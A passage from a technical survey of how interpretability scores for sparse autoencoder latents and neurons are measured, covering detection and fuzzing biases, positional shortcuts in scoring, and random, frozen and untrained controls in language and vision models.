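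For 82% of the latents tested, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the latent. This comparison matters because the latents came from the residual stream halfway through the model, which receives the outputs of all earlier MLPs, so they could have duplicated individual neurons.

Averages over random latents weight every latent equally, although a few account for a disproportionate share of the activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* defines a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input. In the typical SAE it examined, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the activation. The most dominant quarter of latents also scored slightly lower than the rest (61.8% against 64.1%, on a ranking task where guessing gives 16.7%). A random sample therefore makes an SAE look a little more interpretable than an average weighted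 by activity would.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the largest gap. They used public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and selected the most active latents and neurons on a collection of factual statements. GPT-4o-mini predicted the activations. Latents from the residual stream after the MLP scored about 0.6, roughly four times as high as neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, latents fitted to MLP activations scored 0.64, about twice as high as independent components, the best alternative. When the researchers scored units one at a time, the most active latents reached about 0.7, while the most active neurons scored below 0.4.

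Removing the most active latent cut the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, three times as much as removing the most active neuron. Removing a neuron meant setting its activation to zero, but removing a latent also meant replacing the whole activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction. Part of the drop for latents could therefore come from reconstruction errors, unless the probability before removal was also measured with a reconstructed vector.

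The studies all find that the average latent scores higher than the average neuron, but they do not establish how much of the gap is due to the directions themselves. Latents from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also score well, and the scoring procedure treats sparse latents and dense neurons differently in several ways.

### When a broad explanation scores 0.98

Consider a latent that fires only on dates in contracts. Its top examples all contain dates, and the explaining model writes "dates". The scorer then says yes to every activating text. If the negatives are random texts and 4% of them contain a date, it correctly says no to the other 96%, so the detection score is

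$$\frac{1 + 0.96}{2} = 0.98 .$$

The explanation is nevertheless far too broad. If the latent fires in one text in a thousand, only about 2.4% of the texts with a date activate it, since $0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.04) = 0.024$. Someone who used the explanation to find activating texts would get about 40 that don't activate the latent for every one that does.

Fuzzing is even less likely to expose the error, because a negative text would need to contain a marked date, and every other marked token would also have to fit the explanation. In simulation with five random texts, the chance that none contains a date is 82% ($0.96^5 = 0.82$), in which case the explanations "dates" and "dates in contracts" would lead to the same predictions.

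The remedy is to choose negatives similar to the positives. If half of the negatives contain dates outside contracts and the other half are random, the scorer wrongly accepts 52% of them and the score falls to 0.74. If all of them contain such dates, the score falls to 0.5, while the correct explanation still scores 1. AxBench used such hard negatives for labelled concepts, but choosing them is more difficult here because nobody knows in advance how an explanation is wrong. One could use texts that do not activate the latent but are closest in wording to the positives.

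### Density and sign

The same score of 0.98 can hide the opposite error in a neuron. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of texts, and dates account for the strongest tenth of these. Its top examples also lead to the explanation "dates", which is now too narrow. If the positives are top examples, the detection score is again 0.98. If they are random texts that activate the neuron, a tenth contain the dates that drive its strongest responses, and 4% of the others contain a date by chance. The scorer therefore accepts 13.6% of the positives, and the score is

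$$\frac{0.136 + 0.96}{2} = 0.55 .$$

This change makes no difference for the latent, because every text that activates it contains a date. Drawing positives from the whole range of activation therefore lowers the scores of narrow explanations of dense units, and random negatives do little to lower the scores of broad explanations of sparse units. With both choices, the latent in these examples scores 0.43 higher than the neuron, although neither explanation is right.

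Yes-or-no scoring stops working for units that fire on almost no texts or on almost all of them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* notes that a uniform random sample may contain no positives for a very rare latent, so the answer "no" is always right. For a unit that fires on nearly every text, the sample may contain no negatives. Many neurons have some activity on almost every token, so an experimenter has to set a threshold for what counts as active, and that threshold affects the score. In the experiments of *The Knowledge Microscope*, neurons associated with a set of facts were clearly active even on inputs that contained none of those facts, while the latents were largely inactive.

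Fuzzing also penalises units that fire on many tokens of a text, because every marked token has to fit the explanation. If the scorer recognises each correctly marked token with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it accepts 81% of texts with two marks but only 39% of texts with nine.

Cunningham and colleagues' sampling procedure also treats dense units and sparse latents differently. They required the activation to vary within each random fragment. Nearly every fragment meets this condition for a dense unit, but for a sparse latent only the small share of fragments where it fires do. They also skipped any direction with fewer than 20 such fragments out of 50,000, which removes the rarest latents and hardly any dense units.

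In a separate test, Cunningham and colleagues scored directions on random fragments only. All scores fell substantially, but latents still scored higher than the other directions, especially in the early layers. They argue that this test underestimates latents, because a small random sample contains few of their strong activations.

Negative responses need a convention as well. For coordinates and random directions, Cunningham and colleagues replaced negative values with zero, which makes them comparable with latents. Scoring the original values would lower the maximum. If a direction's responses are normally distributed around zero, even a perfect prediction of every positive value, with zero for the rest, has a correlation of only

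$$\frac{1/2}{\sqrt{1/2 - 1/(2\pi)}} \approx 0.86$$

with the original responses. An explanation written from the strongest positive examples says nothing about the negative ones, so it could not do better.

A direction can be active on half of all tokens even after its negative values are set to zero, while a latent's threshold keeps it inactive on most tokens. To test whether the threshold explains the advantage of latents, Cunningham and colleagues kept only the $K$ strongest principal or independent components active on each token, with $K$ equal to the average number of active latents. This restriction explained only a small fraction of the gap between components and latents. They did not report the same test for neurons, so their results don't show how much sparsity contributes to the gap between neurons and latents.

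Among the latents, those with heavier-tailed activations tended to score higher, but the correlation between kurtosis and score was weak. The paper reports it as 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in a table, so kurtosis explains at most 6% of the variance in scores.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes a ranking test that does not divide texts into active and inactive. It sorts inputs into three equal groups by activation, shows a model one text from each group and asks it to rank the three using only the explanation. The score is the share of trials in which the model gets the whole order right. To compare this with older scores, the paper gave each of 80 synthetic features a correct explanation and another that swapped its strong and medium responses. The correct explanation scored higher for all 80 features under the ranking test, for 67 under scoring based on predicted activation levels, and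 for at most 22 under yes-or-no scoring.

### Answering without the explanation

A scorer can also do well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of latents. The main sample was 1,001 scoring runs on 500 random latents from an SAE on GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia had cut each activating text to a 17-token window around the strongest activation, so the peak was the ninth token in 91.3% of them. The marks on activating texts therefore nearly always included the ninth token, while those on negatives almost never did. Answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading anything, gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that produced the published scores.

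Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software, and the exact version is uncertain. If the marks on negatives were instead in random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be reliably ahead of the models. A second rule, which only counts marks and so does not depend on their positions, scored 0.969. Negatives carried 3.6 marks on average and positives 1.9.

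Other software has different versions of the problem. EleutherAI's current program always marks the same position in a negative text, and a rule that checks this position scored 0.978. The program also uses the same random seed to draw examples for the explanation and the test, so 10 of the 50 test examples for each latent had already appeared in the explanation prompt. For a group of Gemma latents with long, uncentred windows, the position rule scored only 0.552, but a rule that counts marks scored 0.981, while the models scored 0.794. Neither rule applies to detection, which shows texts without marks.

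Chen derives a limit on what such rules can achieve. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of marks on positives and negatives, and let $\mathrm{TV}$ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. For every rule that reads only the marks,

$$\mathrm{BA} \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big).$$

If the two distributions are identical, the distance is zero and no rule can beat 0.5. One could make them identical by giving each negative the marks of a random positive of the same length, though Chen has not tested this.

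Simulation has a related weakness, because its test sets combine strongly activating texts with random ones. A simulator can get part of the correlation by guessing which texts are active, without knowing which tokens matter. The score splits into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{\beta \hat{\beta}}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1 - \beta)(1 - \hat{\beta})}\; r_{\text{within}} .$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of the variance in true activations that comes from differences between the texts' averages, and $\hat{\beta}$ is the same share for the predictions. The correlation between the true and predicted text averages is $r_{\text{between}}$, and the correlation within texts is $r_{\text{within}}$. If a simulator gives every token of a text the same value, $\hat{\beta}$ is 1 and the second term disappears, so the simulator's score is at most $\sqrt{\beta}$.

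For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons in the data that Bills and colleagues published, this maximum averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. The files list the five most strongly activating texts first, and predicting activity on those five texts and no others scores 0.227. The comparison shows that a very simple prediction can reach a score of this size, but not that GPT-4 used a shortcut, since GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts.

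There is also little sign that the fuzzing models relied on the marks. In the sample with enough detail to check, the position rule and the right answer disagreed on only 16 items per model. The models rejected all five negatives with a mark in the centre and accepted most of the 11 positives without one. However, sixteen items are too few to be conclusive, and the models were slightly more accurate on latents where counting marks worked well.

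Chen then built a cleaner simulation test for 49 latents, using 64-token windows cut at random positions. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its average score was 0.331, compared with 0.478 on Neuronpedia's short windows, although the two sets differ in more than the position of the peak. When the explanations were shuffled among latents, its score fell to 0.013, so its score depended on them. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194, and 0.019 after shuffling. The latents ranked similarly in both sets (rank correlation 0.73), and a test planned in advance did not show that the shortcut had changed their order.

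Even if shortcuts preserve the order of latents within one dictionary, they could still distort a comparison with neurons, because the same shortcut is worth more for sparse units. Consider a rule that predicts 1 for the centre of each window and 0 elsewhere. If $\pi$ is the share of tokens in the centre, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_o$ are the average activations in the centre and elsewhere, and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of all activations, the rule's simulation score is

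$$r = \frac{(\mu_c - \mu_o)\sqrt{\pi(1 - \pi)}}{\sigma_a} .$$

In 17-token windows, $\pi = 1/17$. The rule scores 0.89 on a latent that fires only in the centre, with a standard deviation of half its average there. It scores only 0.43 on a dense neuron that averages 3 in the centre and 1 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1 in both places. A fair comparison would report, for each type of direction, the score of the best rule of this kind and the scorer's score with shuffled explanations.

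Scores from separate studies are hard to compare because their pipelines differ, so a latent's score of 0.6 in one study should not be compared directly with a neuron's 0.15 in another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in scores to pipeline choices. Chen cites evidence that the text collection and the sampling of examples affect scores more than the SAE's design does, and that they change which latents rank highest.

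### Explanations of what a direction does to the output

All of these scores test an explanation of what activates a unit. OpenAI's announcement of Bills and colleagues' work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, acknowledges that this leaves out the unit's effect on the model. A neuron that responds to full stops might make the model capitalise the next word, or help it count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would get the same score in either case.

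*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. One test checks whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the concept and on no others. The other evaluates the explanation as a causal claim by intervening on the neuron to see whether it carries the concept through the model's computation. Chen takes the work to show that an explanation can have a high simulation score and still miss the unit's causal role.

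A direction's effect on the output may explain it better than the text that activates it, particularly late in the network. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this is one reason their latents' lead shrank in the final layer. One latent there responds to a variety of text inside brackets, which is hard to summarise from examples, but the tokens its direction makes more likely are all forms of a closing bracket. GPT-4 wrote the explanations from the activating text alone, so they could not take this effect into account.

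To find the words that a direction $d$ in the residual stream promotes, one multiplies it by the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final residual stream into one score per word. The largest entries of $W_U d$ correspond to those words. This works for random directions, coordinates and probes as well as for latents, but it ignores processing in later layers, so it is less reliable early in the network. A more direct method is to add the direction to the activations, or remove it, and see how the predictions change. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that responds to apostrophes, the prediction of the letter "s" fell most.

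Explanations from examples describe a latent's encoder, while explanations from output effects describe its decoder direction, and the two can disagree. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives an example from Pythia-160M, where one latent fires on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample but only seven times together, so explanations based on their examples would rightly differ. But their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74. Adding either one to the activations on a set of test prompts raised the model's score for the word "aim" by similar amounts, and the wider changes in its predictions were nearly the same. Explanations based on output effects would therefore be much the same for both latents.

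In other cases, a latent's effect on the output matches the explanation of what activates it. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fires on errors in computer code, from misspelled variables to division by zero. Setting it to three times its maximum activation on a correct program made Claude 3 Sonnet produce an error message. Setting it to a large negative value on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have given without the fault. The explanation "errors in code", written from activating examples alone, correctly predicted both effects. Arad and colleagues found that few latents score high on both input and output, which suggests that such matches are uncommon.

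Chen lists the output-centric descriptions of Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) among several recent attempts to improve explanations. These descriptions need a different test, in which the scorer predicts how the model's output changes when someone amplifies or removes the direction. This test would make comparisons between neurons and latents fairer in one respect, since it does not require a sample of active and inactive texts. It would still need a common rule for the size of the intervention, because the same multiple of maximum activation can change the activations by very different amounts for a latent and a neuron.

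## Random and untrained controls

In language models, the average latent gets a higher interpretability score than the average neuron. The difference could come from the latents' directions, their sparsity, or inputs that would look orderly in almost any layer. Controls help separate these causes by replacing one learned part of the setup with random values and scoring the result the same way.

### What to hold fixed

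A gap between a direction and its control is informative only if the two differ in nothing else. Both need the same layer, the same inputs, the same treatment of negative responses and the same rule for picking examples. Controls differ in what they randomise:

- Isotropic random directions have no preferred orientation, so they show what an arbitrary direction in the layer scores. The rotation test on AlexNet used a set of them at right angles to one another.
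- Covariance-matched directions come from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the layer's activations. They lean towards the parts of the space where activations vary most.
- A random dictionary keeps its decoder directions at their random starting values while an encoder learns when to use them.
- A network with random weights keeps the architecture, the inputs and the method for finding directions, but contains nothing learned from data.

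The choice between isotropic and covariance-matched directions can matter a lot. For example, a 100-dimensional layer might have activations with a variance of 10 along ten perpendicular directions and 1 along the other ninety. The average variance of the response would then be 1.9 along isotropic directions and about 5.5 along covariance-matched ones. If a learned direction beats only the isotropic control, its advantage may come from aligning with high-variance directions, which PCA would also find.

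Comparing a method's latents with random directions shows how much the choice of direction matters, and repeating the comparison in an untrained network shows how much of the difference depends on training. Suppose latents average 0.90 and random directions 0.65 in a trained network, compared with 0.80 and 0.60 in an untrained one. The latents' advantage is 0.25 in the trained network and 0.20 in the untrained one, so most of it would arise without any training.

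A control also has to be scored with the same measure as the real directions. The tuned-lens comparison of 2023 scored singular vectors from the attention heads of Pythia 125M, which are the perpendicular directions that a weight matrix stretches without mixing. Its random vectors came from matrices with the real entries in shuffled order. For one set of vectors, a learned method of translating directions into words raised the average score from 0.116 to 0.167. It also raised the random vectors' score from 0.070 to 0.116, so the gap between the real and random vectors grew only from 0.047 to 0.051.

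### Why a random direction looks unlike a neuron

For a direction $u$ of length one in a layer of $N$ neurons, $1/\sum_i u_i^4$ is a rough count of the neurons it mixes. It equals 1 for a single neuron, $N$ for equal weights on all neurons, and about $N/3$ for a random direction, which is about 86 in a layer of 256 neurons.

A random direction mixes the activations of all the neurons, so its activation profile is dense. If each of the 256 neurons is active on 2% of images, independently of the others, a random direction has a nonzero response to $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%, of images.

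Mixing also makes the profile more bell-shaped. For independent neurons with equal variance and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, the response along $u$ has excess kurtosis

$$\kappa \sum_i u_i^4 \approx \frac{3\kappa}{N + 2} .$$

A neuron that outputs 1 on 2% of images and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of 45. A random direction in the same layer has a value of about 0.5, close to the zero of a normal distribution. Real neurons are correlated, so their mixtures can have heavier tails.

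It is often hard to describe what the top examples of a random direction have in common, because two images can reach the same high response through different neurons. But part of the direction's low score may come from responding to many inputs, because scoring procedures tend to favour sparse responses. A fairer control sets a threshold for each random direction so that it is active about as often as a latent.

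### The best of many directions

Suppose 1% of random directions pass some threshold for interpretability. Someone who scores 256 of them, as many as the layer has units, will find at least one that passes with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 0.92 ,$$

and should expect two or three. One striking direction is therefore weak evidence if it took a few hundred attempts to find. To keep the chance of a false discovery at 5%, the researcher would need a threshold that only 0.02% of random directions pass.

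The best of many directions should be compared with the best of equally many controls. If random directions have independent, normally distributed scores, the best of 256 will be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 73,728 about 4.3. The top latent in a large dictionary would therefore score higher than the top neuron in a smaller layer even if both sets were random. Averages over all directions do not have this bias.

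Optimising a direction to raise its score is a more thorough form of selection, because the algorithm tries far more candidates than any list contains. The control is to run the same search on an untrained network. Scoring the best direction again on new images removes the part of its advantage that came from chance in the original images.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in February and since revised, compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that have a random component. They trained on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 12 and 19, and Llama-3-8B, at layer 16. The dictionaries had 73,728 and 131,072 latents. The three controls were:

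- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
- a frozen encoder, whose weights stay random, so that training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The interpretability scores came from a form of detection, in which a model judges from a latent's written description whether a text activates it. Each of 200 latents per SAE was tested on 50 activating texts and 50 random ones, so guessing would score 0.5. For BatchTopK, a common architecture, ordinary latents averaged 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.87 or 0.88 (the abstract and main text differ). These scores come from one training run per variant. If scores for individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.12, the difference between the two averages has a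 standard error of 0.012, so the gap could be anywhere from almost zero to several hundredths.

Three further tests covered reconstruction, probing and editing. The reconstruction test measured explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. The sparse probing test used only the most informative latent. The causal editing test replaced some latents on a word such as "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo", then checked whether the model changed the targeted fact, such as the country, but not others, such as the language. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents.

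| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
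| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.400 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The control scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, but the one for probing comes from the covariance-matched frozen decoder. Picking the best control for each test mildly biases the comparison in the controls' favour.

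### How random the controls are

The soft-frozen decoder has the best results of the three controls, but it is not very random. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a learned direction orthogonal to it, both of length one. The direction

$$v = 0.8\, r + 0.6\, f$$

also has length one. Its cosine with $r$ is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine with $f$ is 0.6. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, a random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.02 with a given feature. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions reaches only about 0.09. Every soft-frozen latent can therefore move much closer to a feature than the whole random dictionary gets by luck.

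Korznikov and colleagues present the soft-frozen decoder as close to random because they calculate that the probability of any latent coming within a cosine of 0.8 of an arbitrary feature is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent can represent part of a feature at a much lower cosine. They also observed that, after a tenth of training, the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE had cosines near 0.8 with their starting values, and explained variance had reached 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end. The soft-frozen SAE's decoder directions can move just as far from their starting values, so it has as much room to learn as the ordinary SAE had used by that point.

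Among the table's stricter versions, a minimum cosine of 0.95 with the initial decoder direction still allows a cosine of 0.31 with an orthogonal learned direction. Freezing the directions completely lowers explained variance by a further 0.26, more than the 0.16 lost between no constraint and the 0.95 minimum. Editing scores also drop more in this last step. Probing accuracy does not drop at all, so the probing test is insensitive to whether the decoder directions are learned.

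In both frozen-decoder controls, the encoder trains freely and determines each latent's top examples. An interpretable latent in a frozen-decoder SAE therefore shows that an SAE can learn readable activation patterns and attach each one to an arbitrary direction. It is not evidence that random directions are interpretable. The detection score does not reflect the mismatch between pattern and direction. The paper plots the frozen decoder's average detection score but does not give the number.

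The frozen encoder is the closest of the three to scoring random directions with a suitable threshold, but it does not match the trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while fully trained latents averaged 0.90, so detection does distinguish learned encoder weights from random ones on average. However, 30% of 73,728 latents is about 22,000, enough to supply many good examples to anyone looking only for those. The examples the paper shows from the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs come from the top of the 200 latents scored, and their descriptions include "terms related to measurements and quantities".

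### Reading the smaller gaps

The fully frozen SAEs come closest to the trained one on probing. A likely reason is that the test picks the latent that best separates a concept from tens of thousands of candidates, and Korznikov and colleagues note that some will do so by chance. The trained SAE's lead is larger when the probe uses five latents instead of one, at 0.849 against 0.797 for the covariance-matched frozen decoder and 0.731 for the isotropic frozen encoder. It is also larger at layer 19 with one latent, where the figures are 0.806, 0.730 and 0.722.

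Causal editing needs its own baseline because its score averages success at changing the targeted fact with success at preserving the others, and an edit that does nothing succeeds at the second. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE of the same type scored 0.527 and the frozen-encoder SAE 0.498. The frozen-encoder SAE's lead over the failed SAE is therefore only about a third of the trained SAE's lead.

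The word "match" also understates how often trained SAEs outperformed the controls. Across layers, models and two architectures, trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per variant, the tests could easily miss real differences in the remaining comparisons.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their claim as a critique of current metrics, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and recommend interpreting the gaps separately for each metric. They suggest that the encoder may learn to select a few useful directions from a large random dictionary, but do not claim to have confirmed this. They did not test related methods such as transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's computation instead of its activations.

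### A synthetic test with known features

None of these controls can show whether an SAE has found the right features of a language model, because nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 features active on average. They gave four SAE architectures the correct number of latents and sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction was close to it, for instance with a cosine above 0.8.

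When all features were equally common, three of the architectures explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered only 3. The fourth architecture, TopK, which fixes the number of active latents per input, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, some features were active on about 6% of inputs and others on only a few in a million. All four architectures then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%.

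The low percentages partly reflect how rare most of the features were, since the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. Under the distribution used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that recovers 8% of the features may therefore represent over half of the activity correctly. Explained variance is still an unreliable measure of feature recovery, because the SAEs that found only 3 of 3,200 features explained two thirds of the variance.

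The features in this test were independent, unlike those of a real network. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again came closest to the true directions. But on real activations, TopK had no such advantage over its frozen controls.

### Transformers with random weights

Randomising the network instead of the dictionary tests whether an interpretable latent has to come from something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with:

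- the same model at its published starting point, before any training;
- a version in which they redrew every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance;
- a version that also had redrawn weights but kept the trained word embeddings;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding of every token, so that the same word had a different vector each time.

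Redrawing the weights at random with the same mean and variance as the trained weights keeps the scale of the activations closer to the trained model's. On several measures, the redrawn models resembled the trained model more than the model at initialization did.

Heap and colleagues used fuzzing to score 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar scores across the layers, while scores for the version with noise inputs stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored clearly lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues speculate that latents become more specific in larger dictionaries and are therefore easier to classify.

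The noise version also helps address the concern that fuzzing can be solved from the positions of the marks alone, as Chen later showed. A scorer that relied on the marks should have done well on any sparse latents, including those that responded to noise. The chance-level scores suggest that the scoring model used the explanations and the text.

The latents of the random models were simpler than those of the trained ones. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

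$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later latents respond to broader ideas. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. A latent that fires only on the word "stop" gets a high score because it is easy to explain and predict, even though a network can produce such a latent without training.

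### Why a random network has interpretable latents

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that the inputs already contain a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose the activations have the form $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse vector of features, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$ gives

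$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon ,$$

which has the same form and the same sparse features, now along the columns of $WD$. An SAE can look for those directions just as it would have looked for the original ones. A nonlinearity breaks the exact result, but in a small example with three features in two dimensions the pattern survived a random two-layer network.

The second explanation is that random layers themselves make activations look sparser. To test it, they passed artificial data through a random two-layer network and measured how many active latents an SAE needed for a given quality of reconstruction. Before passing through the network, data with sparse features needed far fewer active latents than normally distributed noise with the same mean and spread. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, so the network had made even the noise look sparse. Passing word embeddings through such a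 network also made them easier to reconstruct with few active latents.

Heap and colleagues leave open which effect dominates in transformers, but the result with noise inputs favours the first as an explanation of the interpretability scores. Sparsity that a network adds to noise does not make a latent's firing easier to predict, because the noise has no consistent relation to the text. Predictable latents seem to require a stable vector for each word, which any network with fixed embeddings provides.

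Heap and colleagues discuss chess as a contrasting case. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from trained chess transformers much better than from random ones. An idea in language often coincides with a rare word, but a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, depends on several pieces at once and need not be rare. A random chess network would therefore have less structure already present in its input to pass on.

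The finding concerns average scores, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs miss what a trained model has learned. They tested only the Pythia models and used mainly one explaining model. Their entropy measure captures how specific a latent is to single tokens, which only roughly indicates how abstract it is.

### Untrained vision networks

Klindt and colleagues ran the corresponding test on images, repeating their comparison of neurons and K-means directions on untrained versions of their networks. The directions already scored higher than the neurons before training. Training did change the kind of similarity, however. Average colour predicted the responses of both neurons and directions well in the untrained network, and image labels became better predictors after training. A single similarity measure could have missed this change, so an untrained control is more informative when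 it covers several measures.

The success of colour has a simple cause in the first layer. If $x_c(p)$ is the intensity of colour channel $c$ at position $p$ and $w_c(\delta)$ the filter's weight at offset $\delta$, the average response over $P$ positions, ignoring the image borders, is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_p \sum_{c,\delta} w_c(\delta)\, x_c(p + \delta) = \sum_c \Big(\sum_\delta w_c(\delta)\Big)\, \bar{x}_c ,$$

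where $\bar{x}_c$ is the image's average intensity in channel $c$. Before any nonlinearity, the averaged response of a random filter thus depends only on the average colour of the image. Its top examples will tend to share a colour, and people would find some of them quite coherent. A ReLU before the averaging makes the relation inexact, but colour can still have a large influence.

Zimmermann and colleagues tracked the MIS of a network's units during training and found that the average tended to fall as classification accuracy rose. Random filters that respond to colour can give a similarity model something to match, so the score before training is a better reference point than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

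Korznikov and colleagues ran a smaller comparison between SAEs trained on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and SAEs of the same shape with random weights. For latents that fire on fewer than one image in a thousand, they judged images at four activation levels by eye and reported no score. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

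### Scores that separate trained from untrained

A good score should fall when the thing it measures is absent. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests several scores this way on CLIP embeddings of images from CUB (bird photographs) and COCO (everyday scenes). It compares each score across trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations.

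The monosemanticity score hardly differed between the three SAEs. A second score, which trains a predictor to link latents to labelled attributes, separated them on COCO but not on CUB. A third score, which measures whether neighbouring images in the original embedding remain neighbours among the latents, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. This makes sense because a random linear map tends to preserve distances, while an SAE's training objective can favour changing them.

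Two other scores in the same paper did separate the conditions. MATCHScore treats each latent as on or off and finds the latent, or group of up to three, that best agrees with a labelled attribute, as measured by $F_1$. Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than untrained ones, but an untrained SAE's score also rose as its dictionary grew, because a larger dictionary contains more accidental matches. The paper therefore subtracts the score of an untrained SAE, following the advice to compare the best with the best.

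The other score, TAPAScore, tests the matched latents on pairs of images that differ in one attribute. An image generator might change a bird's breast from solid to spotted, or remove an umbrella from a street scene. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} ,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether any latent matched to the added attribute is active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. If the latents for "spotted" switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.35. If those for "solid" switch off in 35% and on in 5%, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30, and the score is 0.65.

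TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both the untrained SAE and the random activations. Choosing the best match among many latents inflates TAPAScore less than MATCHScore, because a latent that matched an attribute by chance on one set of images is unlikely to respond when an editor changes that attribute in another set. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, MATCHScore kept rising up to 2,048 latents even after the untrained baseline was subtracted, but TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply.

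The control SAE in this study had no trained parts, which makes it easier to beat than one with a trained encoder and a frozen random decoder. Like detection, TAPAScore depends only on when latents are active, so a frozen-decoder SAE could do well on both. Identifying a random decoder requires a test that uses the decoder, such as reconstruction or an intervention on the network.

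## What a higher score says about the representation

Suppose a set of learned directions scores higher than a layer's neurons, and the random and untrained controls do not explain the gap. The scores alone do not show that the layer stores features in superposition, that the network uses these directions, that each direction stands for the concept in its top examples, or that together the directions make up the layer's list of features.

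### From better directions to superposition

Superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has neurons, is not the only explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things and learned directions that respond to only one. The same pattern appears when a layer has exactly as many features as neurons and the features lie along axes that are rotated relative to the neurons.

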